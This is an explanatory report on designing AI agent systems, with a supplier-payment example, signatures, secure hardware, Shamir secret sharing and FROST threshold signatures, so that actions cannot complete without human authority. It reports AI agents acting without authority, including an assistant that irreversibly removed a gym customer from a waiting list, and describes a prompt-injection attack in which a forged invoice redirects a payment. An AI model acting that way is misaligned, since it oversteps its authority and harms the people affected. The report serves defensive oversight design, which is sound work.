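# Using Split, Time-Locked and Sealed Secrets to Keep an AI Agent's Action from Completing Without Authority

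## How an AI agent's request becomes an action, and the cryptography involved

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through ordinary software tools, such as a database query, an email client or a bank's payment interface. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies abroad, describes agents as systems that plan and act without requiring human intervention. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong text, but an agent's mistake can be a wrong payment. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists financial transfers, infrastructure changes, software deployments, information disclosure and the movement of physical devices among the actions that agents now propose.

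Organisations that hand such work to an agent often want a person to authorise the steps that matter. They can write that rule into the software around the agent. They can also use cryptography so that the action has no effect until someone supplies a secret the agent does not hold. Das (2026) calls the second arrangement "non-completability" in *Execution Finality for Agentic AI*. This is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that carries no endorsement from it. Most of the methods are decades older than the term. A company can split the secret among several people, lock it until a date, or store it in a device that releases it only on proof of some condition.

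The question became urgent in 2026, when AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had accessed outside systems without authority. ASD (2026) relayed an ABC News report of a smaller incident, in which an AI assistant changed an Australian gym-booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not reverse the removal.

Suppose a company owes a supplier $250,000. Its agent reads the invoice and prepares the payment, and a finance officer is responsible for authorising it. By default, very little connects the officer's decision to the movement of the money. Following the request from the model to the bank shows why.

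### From the model's output to the bank

A host program surrounds the model and does everything the model cannot do itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and in similar systems. An event, such as a user's message or a scheduled job, starts the process. The host program gathers the standing instructions, relevant memory, descriptions of the available tools and the request, and passes them to the model as text. In the payment example, it also passes along the text of the supplier's invoice.

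The model then produces output. If that output selects a tool, it contains a structured request, the tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments. For the payment it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Example Supplier Ltd",
    "account": "00-1234-5678",
    "amount": "250000.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "invoice": "INV-2207"
  }
}
```

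At this point nothing has happened outside the computer that runs the agent. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer guide for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The host program reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's output and runs the matching code, which may be a function inside the host program or may be on a separate tool server. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own machines.

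Many agents reach separate tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a message format that Anthropic popularised from November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. The tool server receives the name and arguments, turns them into a request that the bank's interface accepts, and attaches a credential. This is usually an API key or an access token, a string of characters that the bank issued to the company to identify the company's software. The bank is the receiving system, where the action takes effect. It checks that the credential is valid and moves the money. A confirmation returns along the same path, the host program appends it to the text, and the model continues until the task is complete or it reaches the host program's step limit.

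The finance officer would usually approve or deny the call in the host program, which can display the pending call and wait for a click. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, states that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny them. In standards language, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from. The NSA guidance quotes the protocol's own documentation as saying that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. It adds that some implementations have no way to codify approvals, and that an already approved tool server can often change what it does without a fresh approval.

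Even with a well-made prompt, the officer's click happens inside the host program, and the bank receives only a request with a valid credential. That request looks the same whether the officer clicked, the officer was away, or a fault in the host program skipped the prompt.

The payment request also changes as the agent carries it out. "Pay the supplier's invoice" contains no account number, so the agent fills one in. Wu and colleagues point out that a request passes through a goal, a plan and one or more tool calls before it becomes a concrete operation, so the final action may differ materially from what the person asked for, and an approval may cover an earlier version of it.

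### Where the credential sits, and who can use it

Someone has to store the bank credential where the tool can find it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) reports that cloud systems commonly keep it in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system hands to every program it starts in that environment) or in a file those programs can read. Tools inherit whatever authority their environment has. When a separate tool server does the work, it often holds the credential itself, according to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), which examines how such servers identify their callers.

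The payment tool, the machine's administrators and anyone who breaks into the machine can therefore use the credential, and so may any other tool that runs in the same environment. Break-ins are a realistic worry because OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in roughly its first half-year, according to a count cited by Pirch and colleagues.

Outsiders can also get the credential used without access to the machine. The model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so someone who controls some of the data can plant instructions in it. This is called prompt injection. For example, a forged invoice might include a false notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. If the model follows it, the tool call specifies the attacker's account, and the host program attaches the company's genuine credential as usual. In all four agents that Pirch and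 colleagues examined, trusted and untrusted text shared the same context.

A common defense is to keep the credential away from the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes vaults that store encrypted tokens apart from the agent's code, but finds that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested one such vault, made by their own employer. The agent's code names a connection, such as one to the software-hosting site GitHub, and a trusted component outside the agent's reach adds the credential to the outgoing request.

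Kenney and colleagues ran 16 probes from inside the agent's environment. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, yet the credential did not appear in any of the 20 environment variables, in the request as the agent's code could see it, or in 12 file locations where such secrets are usually stored. It also did not reach three websites that echo back whatever a caller sends them. A second connection, to an economic-data service, failed because the vault was misconfigured and put the key in the wrong part of the request, though nothing leaked. This was a small functional check of one product, which is how they present it.

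Their threat assessment is more useful for this question than the test. They scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale that runs to 25, using expert judgement rather than measurement. The threat from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The threat from a connection with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15, because a valid token with write permission keeps that permission after the vault is added.

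A vault makes a credential much harder to steal, but it does little to control how the credential is used, since it adds the credential whenever the agent asks for a permitted kind of operation. Even with a perfect vault, an agent with permission to make payments can still pay $250,000 to the wrong account. For the payment to require the officer's authority, it has to depend on something the agent cannot get just by asking.

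The type of credential makes this worse. MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Such a token typically covers a whole category of operations and doesn't specify a payee or amount. The NSA guidance gives the example of a GitHub tool that users had granted blanket access to read and write across all their repositories, public and private. Cryptography can instead limit authority to one exact message, and the first step is to compute the message's digest.

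### Digests, keys and signatures

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one digit of the supplier's account number gives a completely different one. Two properties make digests useful for security:

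- Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest. For a sound 256-bit function the best general attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far beyond any computer.
- Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a digest to an input, unless the possible inputs are few enough to guess. An attacker who knows every detail of a payment except the amount can hash each plausible amount until one matches.

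A digest therefore serves as a fingerprint of the exact bytes in a payment record. "250000.00" and "250,000" mean the same to a person but produce different digests, so everyone who computes or checks a digest must first agree on a single way of writing the record.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys, which are very large numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and can publish the public key, because working out the private key from the public one is infeasible with the computers and methods now available. Three procedures make up a signature scheme:

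- *KeyGen* produces a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*.
- *Sign*(*sk*, *m*) produces a signature *s* on a message *m*. In practice the procedure first reduces *m* to its digest.
- *Verify*(*pk*, *m*, *s*) returns "valid" or "invalid".

To be secure, a signature scheme must prevent anyone without *sk* from producing a valid signature on a new message, even if they have seen many signatures on other messages.

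Suppose the finance officer holds a private key, the bank has her public key, and she signs the payment record. If the agent or an intruder between the company and the bank then changes the account number, *Verify* returns "invalid". The bearer token was not tied to the payment in this way. The request never includes the private key, so the bank's logs and the tool server hold nothing that could be used to sign a second payment.

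A valid signature establishes only that someone with the use of that private key signed exactly those bytes. It doesn't show that the officer read or understood them. A copied signature is also still valid, so an attacker, or a retry after a network fault, could submit the same signed record twice and send $500,000. The usual remedy is to put a unique number and an expiry time inside the signed record, and to have the bank refuse any number it has already processed. The NSA guidance recommends both expiry times and replay protection for MCP messages, which are not currently required to have either. All of this depends on the bank running *Verify* and acting on the result, because a bank's computers can usually move money without any signature from the customer.

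### Encryption and protected hardware

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which can't be read without a key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Public-key methods are slow on large files, so software normally encrypts the file with a new symmetric key, often of 128 or 256 bits, and then encrypts only that short key with the recipient's public key.

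Controlling a key of a few bytes is therefore enough to control the use of a very large file. An agent could copy an entire encrypted software release to every server the company owns and still be unable to run it without the key. Whoever supplies the key decides when the release becomes usable. A payment order is different because the agent wrote it and knows what it contains, so the secret to withhold is normally a signing key.

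Keys are data, and copying one leaves no mark on the original. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that guards against undetected copying. It generates keys internally, signs and decrypts inside its casing, and does not export the private key in readable form. Banks keep HSMs in data centres, and smart cards apply a similar idea on a much smaller scale.

An HSM protects a key very well against theft, but it has the same weakness as the vault because it signs whatever an authorised caller submits. If the company stores the officer's key in an HSM and lets the agent's host program call it, the agent can obtain her signature at any time. Her key has to be kept in a device that signs only after she takes some action, such as typing a PIN into the device itself.

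A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that protects a running program as well as its keys. The rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator, should be unable to read or alter what is inside. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program is running there. To do this, the processor computes a digest of the program as the program loads, and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote party checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the program it expected. If both checks pass, it can send the program an encrypted secret. The remote party has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design.

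Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether it does the right thing. Das similarly argues that both kinds of hardware can protect secrets and computation but do not by themselves force anyone to compare the pending operation with the approved one. A payment program inside a TEE may hold its key safely and attest correctly every time, but it will still sign a $250,000 payment to a stranger if the agent supplies the stranger's account number and the program doesn't check it against what the officer approved.

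## What it means for an action to be impossible to finish

If a payment program signs whatever the agent submits, the agent can finish a payment on its own. The finance officer wants a payment that nobody can finish until she agrees. Whether a payment meets that standard depends on which computers and people an attacker controls, so a useful definition of "impossible to finish" has to specify them.

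An action is impossible for a given set of compromised parties to finish if its effect requires a value, called the completion secret, that they neither hold nor can compute, and whoever holds that secret releases it only on a stated condition. In the supplier's case, the effect is $250,000 leaving the company's account, the compromised parties might be the model and its host program, and the condition is the officer's agreement to this payment.

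A holder can use a secret without giving it to anyone, as the officer does when her device signs a payment record with her signing key. Releasing a decryption key gives the holder less control, because anyone who receives it can keep a copy. If releasing a key is meant to authorise one action, that key must not unlock anything else.

### Four premises

The definition holds only if four things are true:

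1. *Coverage*: every route to the effect needs the secret.
2. *Secrecy*: the compromised parties do not have the secret and cannot work it out.
3. *Release*: the holder gives out the secret, or uses it, only when the condition holds.
4. *Authority*: the condition holds only if someone entitled to authorise the action has done so.

Together they let an observer reason from the effect back to a person's decision:

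effect occurs → secret used → secret released → condition held → action authorised

Each arrow depends on one premise, in the order of the list, and if any premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows. Coverage fails if the bank requires the officer's signature on its new interface but still accepts unsigned payment files on an old one. Secrecy fails if someone stores her key in a file on the agent's machine. Release fails if her key is in an HSM that signs for the host program at any time. Authority can fail even when all the cryptography works. If the condition is "an invoice for this amount exists", a forged invoice satisfies it.

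A secret must also be hard to guess. If it is one of *N* equally likely values and an attacker can try *q* of them, the chance of success is *q*/*N*. Three tries at a six-digit code have a three in a million chance of success, but a million different tries are certain to succeed, so the security of a short code depends on a component that reliably limits attempts. A 128-bit key needs no such limit, because an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second for a century would have about one chance in 10<sup>17</sup> of finding it.

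Cryptography is very good at secrecy and can help with release, since the holder's device can check a signature before it acts. It helps much less with the other two premises, because somebody has to know that the bank's old interface exists, and somebody has to decide who may approve a payment and what counts as approval.

The reasoning shows that a completed payment had authority, but an authorised payment can still fail to complete. For example, if the officer loses her only key, nobody can pay the supplier.

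### Where the check happens, and who can defeat it

The approval prompt from the payment example is a check in the agent's host program, so anyone who takes over that program can skip it.

A verification gate puts the check in the receiving system, out of the agent's reach, as when the bank checks the officer's signature. An attacker can control the model, the host program and the tool server and still fail, because none of them can sign. But the bank's own server can move money without a signature, so an intruder there can pay anyone.

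With a missing-secret gate, the receiving system cannot produce the effect either. If a server stores an encrypted software release but not the key, an intruder who rewrites every program on that server still can't run the release. The intruder has to get the key from its holder or wait until the holder releases it.

The table shows whether an attacker can finish the action before the secret is released, assuming the check works and no other route exists.

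| What the attacker controls | Check in the agent's host | Verification gate | Missing-secret gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output only | No | No | No |
| The host program and its credentials | Yes | No | No |
| The receiving system | Yes | Yes | No |
| The officer's approval account or key | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A claim that an action "cannot complete" therefore means little unless it is clear which row it refers to. For a company worried mainly about its own agent, a verification gate at the bank already provides most of the protection it needs. A bank also has good reasons to remain able to move money without a customer's signature, such as to reverse a fraud or obey a court order.

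Another practical advantage of the missing-secret gate is that nobody can switch it off. *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft related to the one that uses the term "non-completability", describes an on-call engineer who relaxes a check during an incident to clear a queue of requests. The draft requires explicit authorisation and an audit record for any such change, and Das accepts that this is a matter of operational discipline. With a missing-secret gate, the engineer has no setting to change, so the queue waits until someone supplies the secrets. That delay may itself be a serious problem.

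### Five actions tested against the definition

Some effects need a secret by nature. Others need none, and engineers have to redesign the system before there is anything to withhold.

An encrypted software release fits best. If a vendor encrypts an update before delivery and keeps the key, the agent only ever has the ciphertext, and nobody has to redesign anything. If the agent compiled the release itself, encrypting it afterwards achieves little, because the agent had a readable copy and can install that copy on any server that accepts unencrypted programs. To prevent that, the servers would have to reject every program that lacks an approved signature. This check is a verification gate, and an intruder with full control of a server can remove it.

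The bank payment works well as a verification gate, but only the bank can redesign it into anything stronger. Das would put the control at the component that first releases a payment into an irrevocable settlement path. A bank might, for example, keep the key for outgoing transfers in a separate device that signs only when the officer's signature accompanies the transfer. An intruder on the payment server could still falsify balances inside the bank but could not send money to another bank. Cryptocurrency is already closer to this goal because many independently run computers check the signature on each transfer, so a company's payment server that lacks the key cannot produce a transfer they will accept.

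An email is harder, because an agent that can already send email has the text, and its host program has the account's credential, so it needs nothing more to send a wrong one. The company has to move that credential to a relay outside the agent's reach, then close the other ways out, including chat tools, web forms and any site where the agent can post text. Even then, the secret may protect less than the company intended, because people can read leaked text without a key. The company can still withhold its signature. Many organisations sign outgoing mail with a private key, and receiving mail servers check the signature against a public key. If only the relay can use the private key, the agent may still find a way to leak the text, but it can't send the text as authenticated company mail.

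Deleting a database is the worst fit of the five because destroying data requires no information. An agent with write access can overwrite the records, and encryption makes this easier, because erasing one short key makes all the records unreadable. Das lists the storage system's delete function as a place for the control. A check there is useful, but it is a verification gate that whoever runs the storage can bypass.

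The redesign has to start by making the agent's own deletion reversible. The database can mark records as deleted and keep them for 30 days, while a second copy goes to storage that the agent's credentials cannot access. Permanent erasure then becomes a separate step that requires the officer's signature. To protect against a compromised storage operator as well, the company needs redundancy rather than a secret, with copies held by several operators so that no single one can destroy them all.

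A motorised valve opens when current from any source reaches its motor. A controller can require a signed command before it closes the circuit. For industrial equipment, Das proposes checking the operator's authority, the state of the plant and its safety limits at the protected controller or the actuator's interface. Das gives an indicative time budget of under 10 milliseconds, which rules out a call to a remote server. But a technician can still open the valve without a command by wiring around the controller or turning a hand wheel.

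The redesign here is largely mechanical. Engineers would have to seal the controller and motor in one housing and remove the hand wheel. They may rightly refuse to do this to a valve that must open in an emergency. Security engineers usually want a control to fail closed, meaning that it blocks an action whenever it cannot verify authority, but such a control on a pressure-relief valve could cause an explosion.

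### Permissive Action Links

Designers of nuclear weapons faced a version of the valve problem around 1960. Allied aircraft in Europe stood on alert with American weapons on board, and at one German airfield inspectors found that the only US control was a young sentry with a carbine. Designers responded with the Permissive Action Link (PAL), which Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, calls a cryptographic combination lock on the weapon. Bellovin lists the parties it should stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured US troops, and allies, who were the original motivation. In this report's terms, these are the parties a designer should assume are compromised.

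In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which is public, President Kennedy committed the government to buy permissive action links (PALs) for all nuclear weapons at NATO commands, for both American and other forces. But in 1974 the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, and full installation took about two more years.

A declassified January 1961 memo by the physicist Harold Agnew outlines a prototype in which a coded receiver deep inside a nuclear weapon interrupts the arming circuits until the right signal arrives. The first locks in service were mechanical, with three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each know half the code. Published accounts of newer models describe codes of 6 or 12 digits, a limit on wrong attempts, and a protective skin that makes the weapon unusable if someone breaks through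 it.

Agnew's receiver is a verification gate, because the weapon already contains everything it needs and the code only operates a switch. Its strength came mostly from coverage, since designers buried the switch where nobody could easily wire around it and later designed the weapon so that trying to do so would ruin it. Secrecy gave weaker protection, because a four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities and someone could try them all without a limit on attempts.

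Outsiders can only guess whether any PAL is a missing-secret gate. A popular theory is that the code decrypts data the weapon needs to fire properly, but no public document confirms this. Newer PALs accept several different codes for the same weapon, which suggests a less direct arrangement. Writers in the 1980s reported a belief that even a national laboratory with a full set of drawings could not detonate a captured weapon without the code, but outsiders cannot test that.

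In the best-known story about nuclear launch codes, Bruce Blair, who wrote about nuclear command, reported that the unlock code at US missile silos had been set to 00000000. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems", which are separate. The story is therefore poor evidence about PALs, but it still illustrates that even a well-made lock protects nothing if everyone knows the code.

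American practice also separates the means of unlocking a weapon from the authority to use it. The codes that a president carries identify the president and authenticate an order, but they do not unlock anything. More people have access to the PAL codes, which do unlock weapons, so a commander might be able to unlock a weapon without any authority to use it. Military procedure then has to prevent unauthorized use. The Navy long relied even more on procedure. Its submarines carried weapons without PALs because capture was unlikely and communication unreliable, and a launch instead required several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew.

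### The Das drafts

Sangam Das, an independent inventor in India, applies the idea to AI agents in a family of Internet-Drafts. The fullest statement is Das (2026), *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)*. Like its companions, it is one person's work in progress, and it expires in March 2027 unless Das renews it. The draft lists 32 Indian provisional patent applications and 11 international ones for the ideas. Das concedes that the components, such as capability tokens, policy checks and sealed keys, are already known, and claims the particular sequence as the contribution.

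On what Das calls the base path, software first turns the agent's output into a structured proposal that has no effect. A protected checker, such as a program inside a TEE, then ties the proposal to a digest, a destination, a purpose and the current version of the policy. It confirms that an approved system produced the output, checks the sources and factual claims behind it, simulates the consequence and compares the result with permitted limits. Besides approving or rejecting the action, the checker may delay it, reduce its size or send it to a person. If the action passes, the checker issues a single-use "Execution Handle" valid for that proposal at one receiving system, which verifies the handle before acting.

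That is a verification gate with an elaborate condition in front of it. The "non-completability" path adds the missing secret. The receiving system lacks some "execution material" that the action needs until the handle releases, reconstructs, unseals, combines or activates it. The draft gives little detail beyond these verbs. It does not specify what the material would be for a payment or a deletion, and the field for the material is optional in its data format for handles.

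*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) gives examples of what a system might withhold from an AI accelerator's output, such as the release of plaintext or a signal that enables writing, transmitting or committing. If the output is encrypted and the receiving system has no key, that system lacks a secret it needs. But a write-enable signal is usually just a setting, and a compromised controller can change its own settings. Das also requires a gateway to control the effect itself, not merely perform checks. This is a sound requirement for coverage, but a verification gate on the only available route would meet it, so a reader cannot tell from the word "non-completable" alone whether the receiving system lacks anything.

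The same ambiguity affects the advice on deployment. For older systems, Das suggests putting a proxy in front of the unmodified system. The proxy at first only records when a handle is missing, then moves in stages to blocking actions that lack one. This is a sensible way to introduce a verification gate, but it cannot produce a missing-secret gate, because the old system behind the proxy can still do everything it could before.

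The main draft lists twelve threats from four kinds of adversary: outsiders, a manipulated model, insiders, and attackers who control part of the infrastructure. The threats are easier to assess when sorted by the premise each one attacks.

| Premise | Threats | Response in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Calling the receiving system directly; pushing a risky action onto the base path | Accept only valid handles; fix the required path when the proposal is created |
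| Secrecy | Taking over the receiving system; reading the sealed material through timing or power use | Keep the material out of the receiving system; use standard hardware defenses |
| Release | Forging or replaying a handle; changed conditions after approval; fabricated evidence; taking over the checker | Single use and expiry; fresh policy checks; signed evidence; several independent checkers |
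| Authority | Prompt injection; a poisoned record of what normal behaviour looks like; agents whose steps are harmless only when taken separately | Check against outside evidence; assess combined effects |

The remaining threat is flooding the system in the hope that operators will disable it. Das says the system must still fail closed, and relies on spare capacity and faster handling of low-risk actions to keep it available.

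In the downgrade threat, an attacker steers a high-risk action onto the base path, where a compromised receiving system is enough to complete it. Das would record the required path in the proposal and have the receiving system refuse a base-path handle for such an action. This response is weaker than it looks, because a compromised receiving system would not refuse. If the system can produce the effect on the base path at all, it never needed the secret, and coverage has already failed. The only real remedy is to build a receiving system that cannot perform that kind of action on any path without the withheld material.

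An attacker might also achieve the same effect through an unchecked route, such as a debugging endpoint or an old version of an interface. Das writes that cryptography at a single point cannot close such a route, and that any route the deployer fails to list stays fully unprotected. The later comparison with software-only enforcement considers how often real agents find these routes.

Das has published code for several of the drafts. The code for the main draft runs the base path in software. It passed all 74 of its tests, which include replayed handles, expired policies and attempts to change the recipient after approval. A full run averaged about 0.45 milliseconds on one machine, with no network, special hardware or real payment system. Das states that the code does not demonstrate "physical non-completability".

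The code authenticates handles with HMAC-SHA-256, in which the party that checks a tag uses the same key as the party that made it. A receiving system built this way therefore has the key it would need to forge its own approvals. The code for *Computation Is Not Authority* offers a variant with public-key signatures, which removes that weakness. Its 58 tests passed, and when 100 attempts to use one approval ran concurrently, exactly one succeeded. But the checker, the approval's holder and the receiving system are all ordinary Python objects, and Das says they provide no hardware security boundary. The tests are decent evidence that the bookkeeping for single-use approvals works, but they provide no evidence about withheld secrets.

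Das also acknowledges that the main draft has no protocol for managing keys or attesting the checker, no measured speed for the non-completability path and no tests against a real tool-calling system. The draft leaves open whether the AI provider, the customer or a third party should run the checker, and it has no rule for a batch of database changes that fails halfway. The second code base has a similar gap. It marks an approval as used before it carries out the action, so, as Das notes, a crash between those two steps leaves the outcome ambiguous. After such a crash, the officer handling the supplier's payment would not know whether approving it again would pay the invoice twice.

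The most important limit is that anyone who takes over the checker, which controls release, can approve anything. A missing secret at the receiving system doesn't help, because the checker will release it. Das says that a design with a single checker cannot fully defend against this, and recommends requiring several independent checkers to agree, for example through a threshold rule that prevents any one of them from releasing the secret alone.

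## Splitting the secret among several holders

A designer who wants to require two people to agree before an action could give each of them half of the secret, as with the four-digit codes of some Permissive Action Links. But each person then needs to try at most 100 combinations to guess the other half of a four-digit code, and if one of them forgets her half, the other half is useless.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solved both problems. Shamir's method divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *t* of them recover it, while any *t* − 1 reveal nothing about it. He began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 padlocks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's method requires each scientist to carry only one number.

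### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

To share a secret among three holders so that any two can recover it, a program called the dealer draws a random straight line whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. The dealer gives the first holder the line's height at *x* = 1, the second its height at *x* = 2 and the third its height at *x* = 3. Any two holders can work out the line from their two points, but one holder can't, because countless lines pass through a single point.

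The dealer works modulo a prime number, in this example 17. The only numbers are 0 to 16, and counting returns to 0 after 16, so 21 becomes 4. Division still works because every number except 0 can be multiplied by one of these numbers to give 1. For example, 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17, so dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9.

Suppose the secret is 11 and the dealer picks a slope of 5 at random:

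*f*(*x*) = 11 + 5*x* (mod 17)

- *f*(1) = 16
- *f*(2) = 21 = 4
- *f*(3) = 26 = 9

The first and third holders can recover the secret. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, the line goes from 16 to 9, a change of −7, which is 10 modulo 17. That is two steps, so the slope is 5. One step back from *x* = 1 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11.

Software usually gets the same answer by multiplying each share by a number called its Lagrange coefficient and adding the results. For two holders at positions *i* and *j*, the coefficient of holder *i* is *j*/(*j* − *i*). Modulo 17, the first holder's coefficient is 3/2 = 10 and the third holder's is 1/(−2) = 8. The sum is 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which is again 11 modulo 17. The coefficients depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can compute them in advance.

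One holder alone learns nothing about the secret from her share. The first holder knows that the secret plus the slope equals 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16, and if the secret were 1, the slope would be 15. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope in this way. The dealer chose the slope at random from 17 equally likely values, so every secret is still as likely as it was before she saw her share, and more computing power wouldn't help her narrow them down.

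For higher thresholds, the dealer replaces the line with a curve, a polynomial with *t* coefficients. The first coefficient is the secret, and the dealer picks the rest at random. Real systems use a far larger prime, often around 2<sup>252</sup>, so that nobody can guess the secret.

Shamir also pointed out that a dealer can issue new shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line with the same height at *x* = 0. With a slope of 2, the shares become 13, 15 and 0. A thief who stole 16 from the first holder before the change and 15 from the second holder after it would compute 0 instead of 11. Refreshing works only if the holders destroy their old shares, and it doesn't help if the thief already has two shares from the same set.

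### Why rebuilding a signing key is risky

Shamir's main example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive has a magnetic card with one share of the signing key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and then destroys the key. Shamir wrote that the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret information.

That is true only between uses. While the device is signing, it has the whole key, and a device that an attacker has tampered with could keep a copy. The executives would have agreed to one check, but the attacker could then sign any number of others without a card.

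Rebuilding the key is acceptable when it unlocks only one thing. If a vendor encrypts each software release under a separate key, the holders can rebuild that key on the servers when they approve the release, because the servers need the readable program anyway. But a signing key for a bank account can authorise every future payment, so rebuilding it for one payment puts all the others at risk.

A threshold signature avoids this. Each holder uses her share to compute a partial result for one message, and the partial results combine into one ordinary-looking signature on that message. Nobody, including the holders, ever has the complete key. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reports that demand for threshold signatures has grown because anyone who has a blockchain signing key controls the assets behind it and can make irreversible transfers.

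### How FROST produces a joint signature

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method in detail. The Internet Research Task Force published it as an informational document rather than a standard. Two versions of FROST produce signatures that existing software for Ed25519 and Ed448, two common signature schemes, can check. A bank that already accepts Ed25519 signatures could therefore check a FROST signature without needing to know that several people made it.

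FROST builds on the Schnorr signature, which is easiest to follow with one signer. The scheme uses a fixed public value *G* that anyone can multiply by a number, while working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible. The signer's private key is a number *s*, and her public key is *sG*. To sign a message, she does the following:

1. She picks a random number *r*, called a nonce, and computes *R* = *rG*.
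2. She hashes *R*, her public key and the message to get a number *c*, the challenge.
3. She computes *z* = *r* + *cs*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*).

The bank checks that *zG* equals *R* plus *c* times the public key. Only someone who knows *s* can produce a *z* that passes, and the random *r* prevents anyone from working out *s* from *z*.

The calculation uses the private key *s* only in one multiplication and one addition. Since *s* is a sum of shares, each multiplied by its Lagrange coefficient, each holder can compute her own part of *cs*, and somebody else can add up the parts. FROST does this in four stages.

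*Key generation.* A dealer creates a key *s*, splits it by Shamir's method and sends each holder her share *s<sub>i</sub>*. The dealer also publishes *G* multiplied by each coefficient of the polynomial, so each holder can check that her share comes from the same polynomial as the others. The dealer must then delete its copies of the key and the shares. The holders can avoid a dealer by running a distributed key generation protocol, in which each holder deals out shares of her own random number and adds the shares she receives. The key is the sum of these random numbers, and nobody ever computes it.

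In round one, each holder who will sign picks two fresh nonces, *d<sub>i</sub>* and *e<sub>i</sub>*, and keeps them secret. She sends her commitments, *d<sub>i</sub>G* and *e<sub>i</sub>G*, to a coordinator, a program that passes messages between the holders.

*Round two.* The coordinator sends every signing holder the message and the full list of commitments. From these, each holder computes the common value *R*, the challenge *c* and a number *ρ<sub>i</sub>* called her binding factor. She then sends back her response:

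*z<sub>i</sub>* = (*d<sub>i</sub>* + *ρ<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub>*) + *c* × *λ<sub>i</sub>* × *s<sub>i</sub>*

The bracket is her nonce part, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is her Lagrange coefficient and *s<sub>i</sub>* is her key share.

*Aggregation.* The coordinator adds the responses to get *z* and should check the signature (*R*, *z*) against the group's public key before releasing it.

The earlier example shows the arithmetic. The key is 11, the first and third holders sign, and the challenge is 6. All values are modulo 17.

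| | First holder | Third holder |
|---|---|---|
| Key share | 16 | 9 |
| Lagrange coefficient | 10 | 8 |
| Nonce part | 7 | 14 |
| Response | 7 + 6 × 10 × 16 = 15 | 14 + 6 × 8 × 9 = 4 |

The responses add up to 19, which is 2 modulo 17. A single signer with the whole key, 11, and the combined nonce, 21 (4 modulo 17), would have computed 4 + 6 × 11 = 70, which is also 2 modulo 17. The coordinator gets the right answer even though no one used the whole key in the calculation.

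The binding factor prevents an attack on older threshold schemes, in which an attacker could combine responses from several signing sessions to forge a signature. Each holder computes her factor from the message and everyone's commitments, so her response is valid only in that session. The officer's response for the supplier's invoice therefore cannot be used for a different payment, or for the same payment in a new session.

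Nonces are the most fragile part. Each response is one equation with three unknowns (the two nonces and the key share), so if a holder's device uses the same two nonces three times, anyone who collects the responses can usually solve for her share. Connolly and colleagues therefore require each holder to delete her nonces after signing. They also rule out computing nonces from the message by a fixed rule, as ordinary Ed25519 does, because in a joint protocol that can expose the entire key. A company should be especially careful when restoring a signing device from a backup, since the restored copy might still contain nonces the device has already used.

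The coordinator never receives a secret, so the agent's own host program could serve as coordinator. An attacker who takes over the host program can block signatures but cannot forge one. A single bad holder can also block a signature by sending a wrong response. The coordinator can identify that holder by checking each response separately, but it then has to start again without them. Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, a wrapper protocol for groups that need signing to succeed despite such holders.

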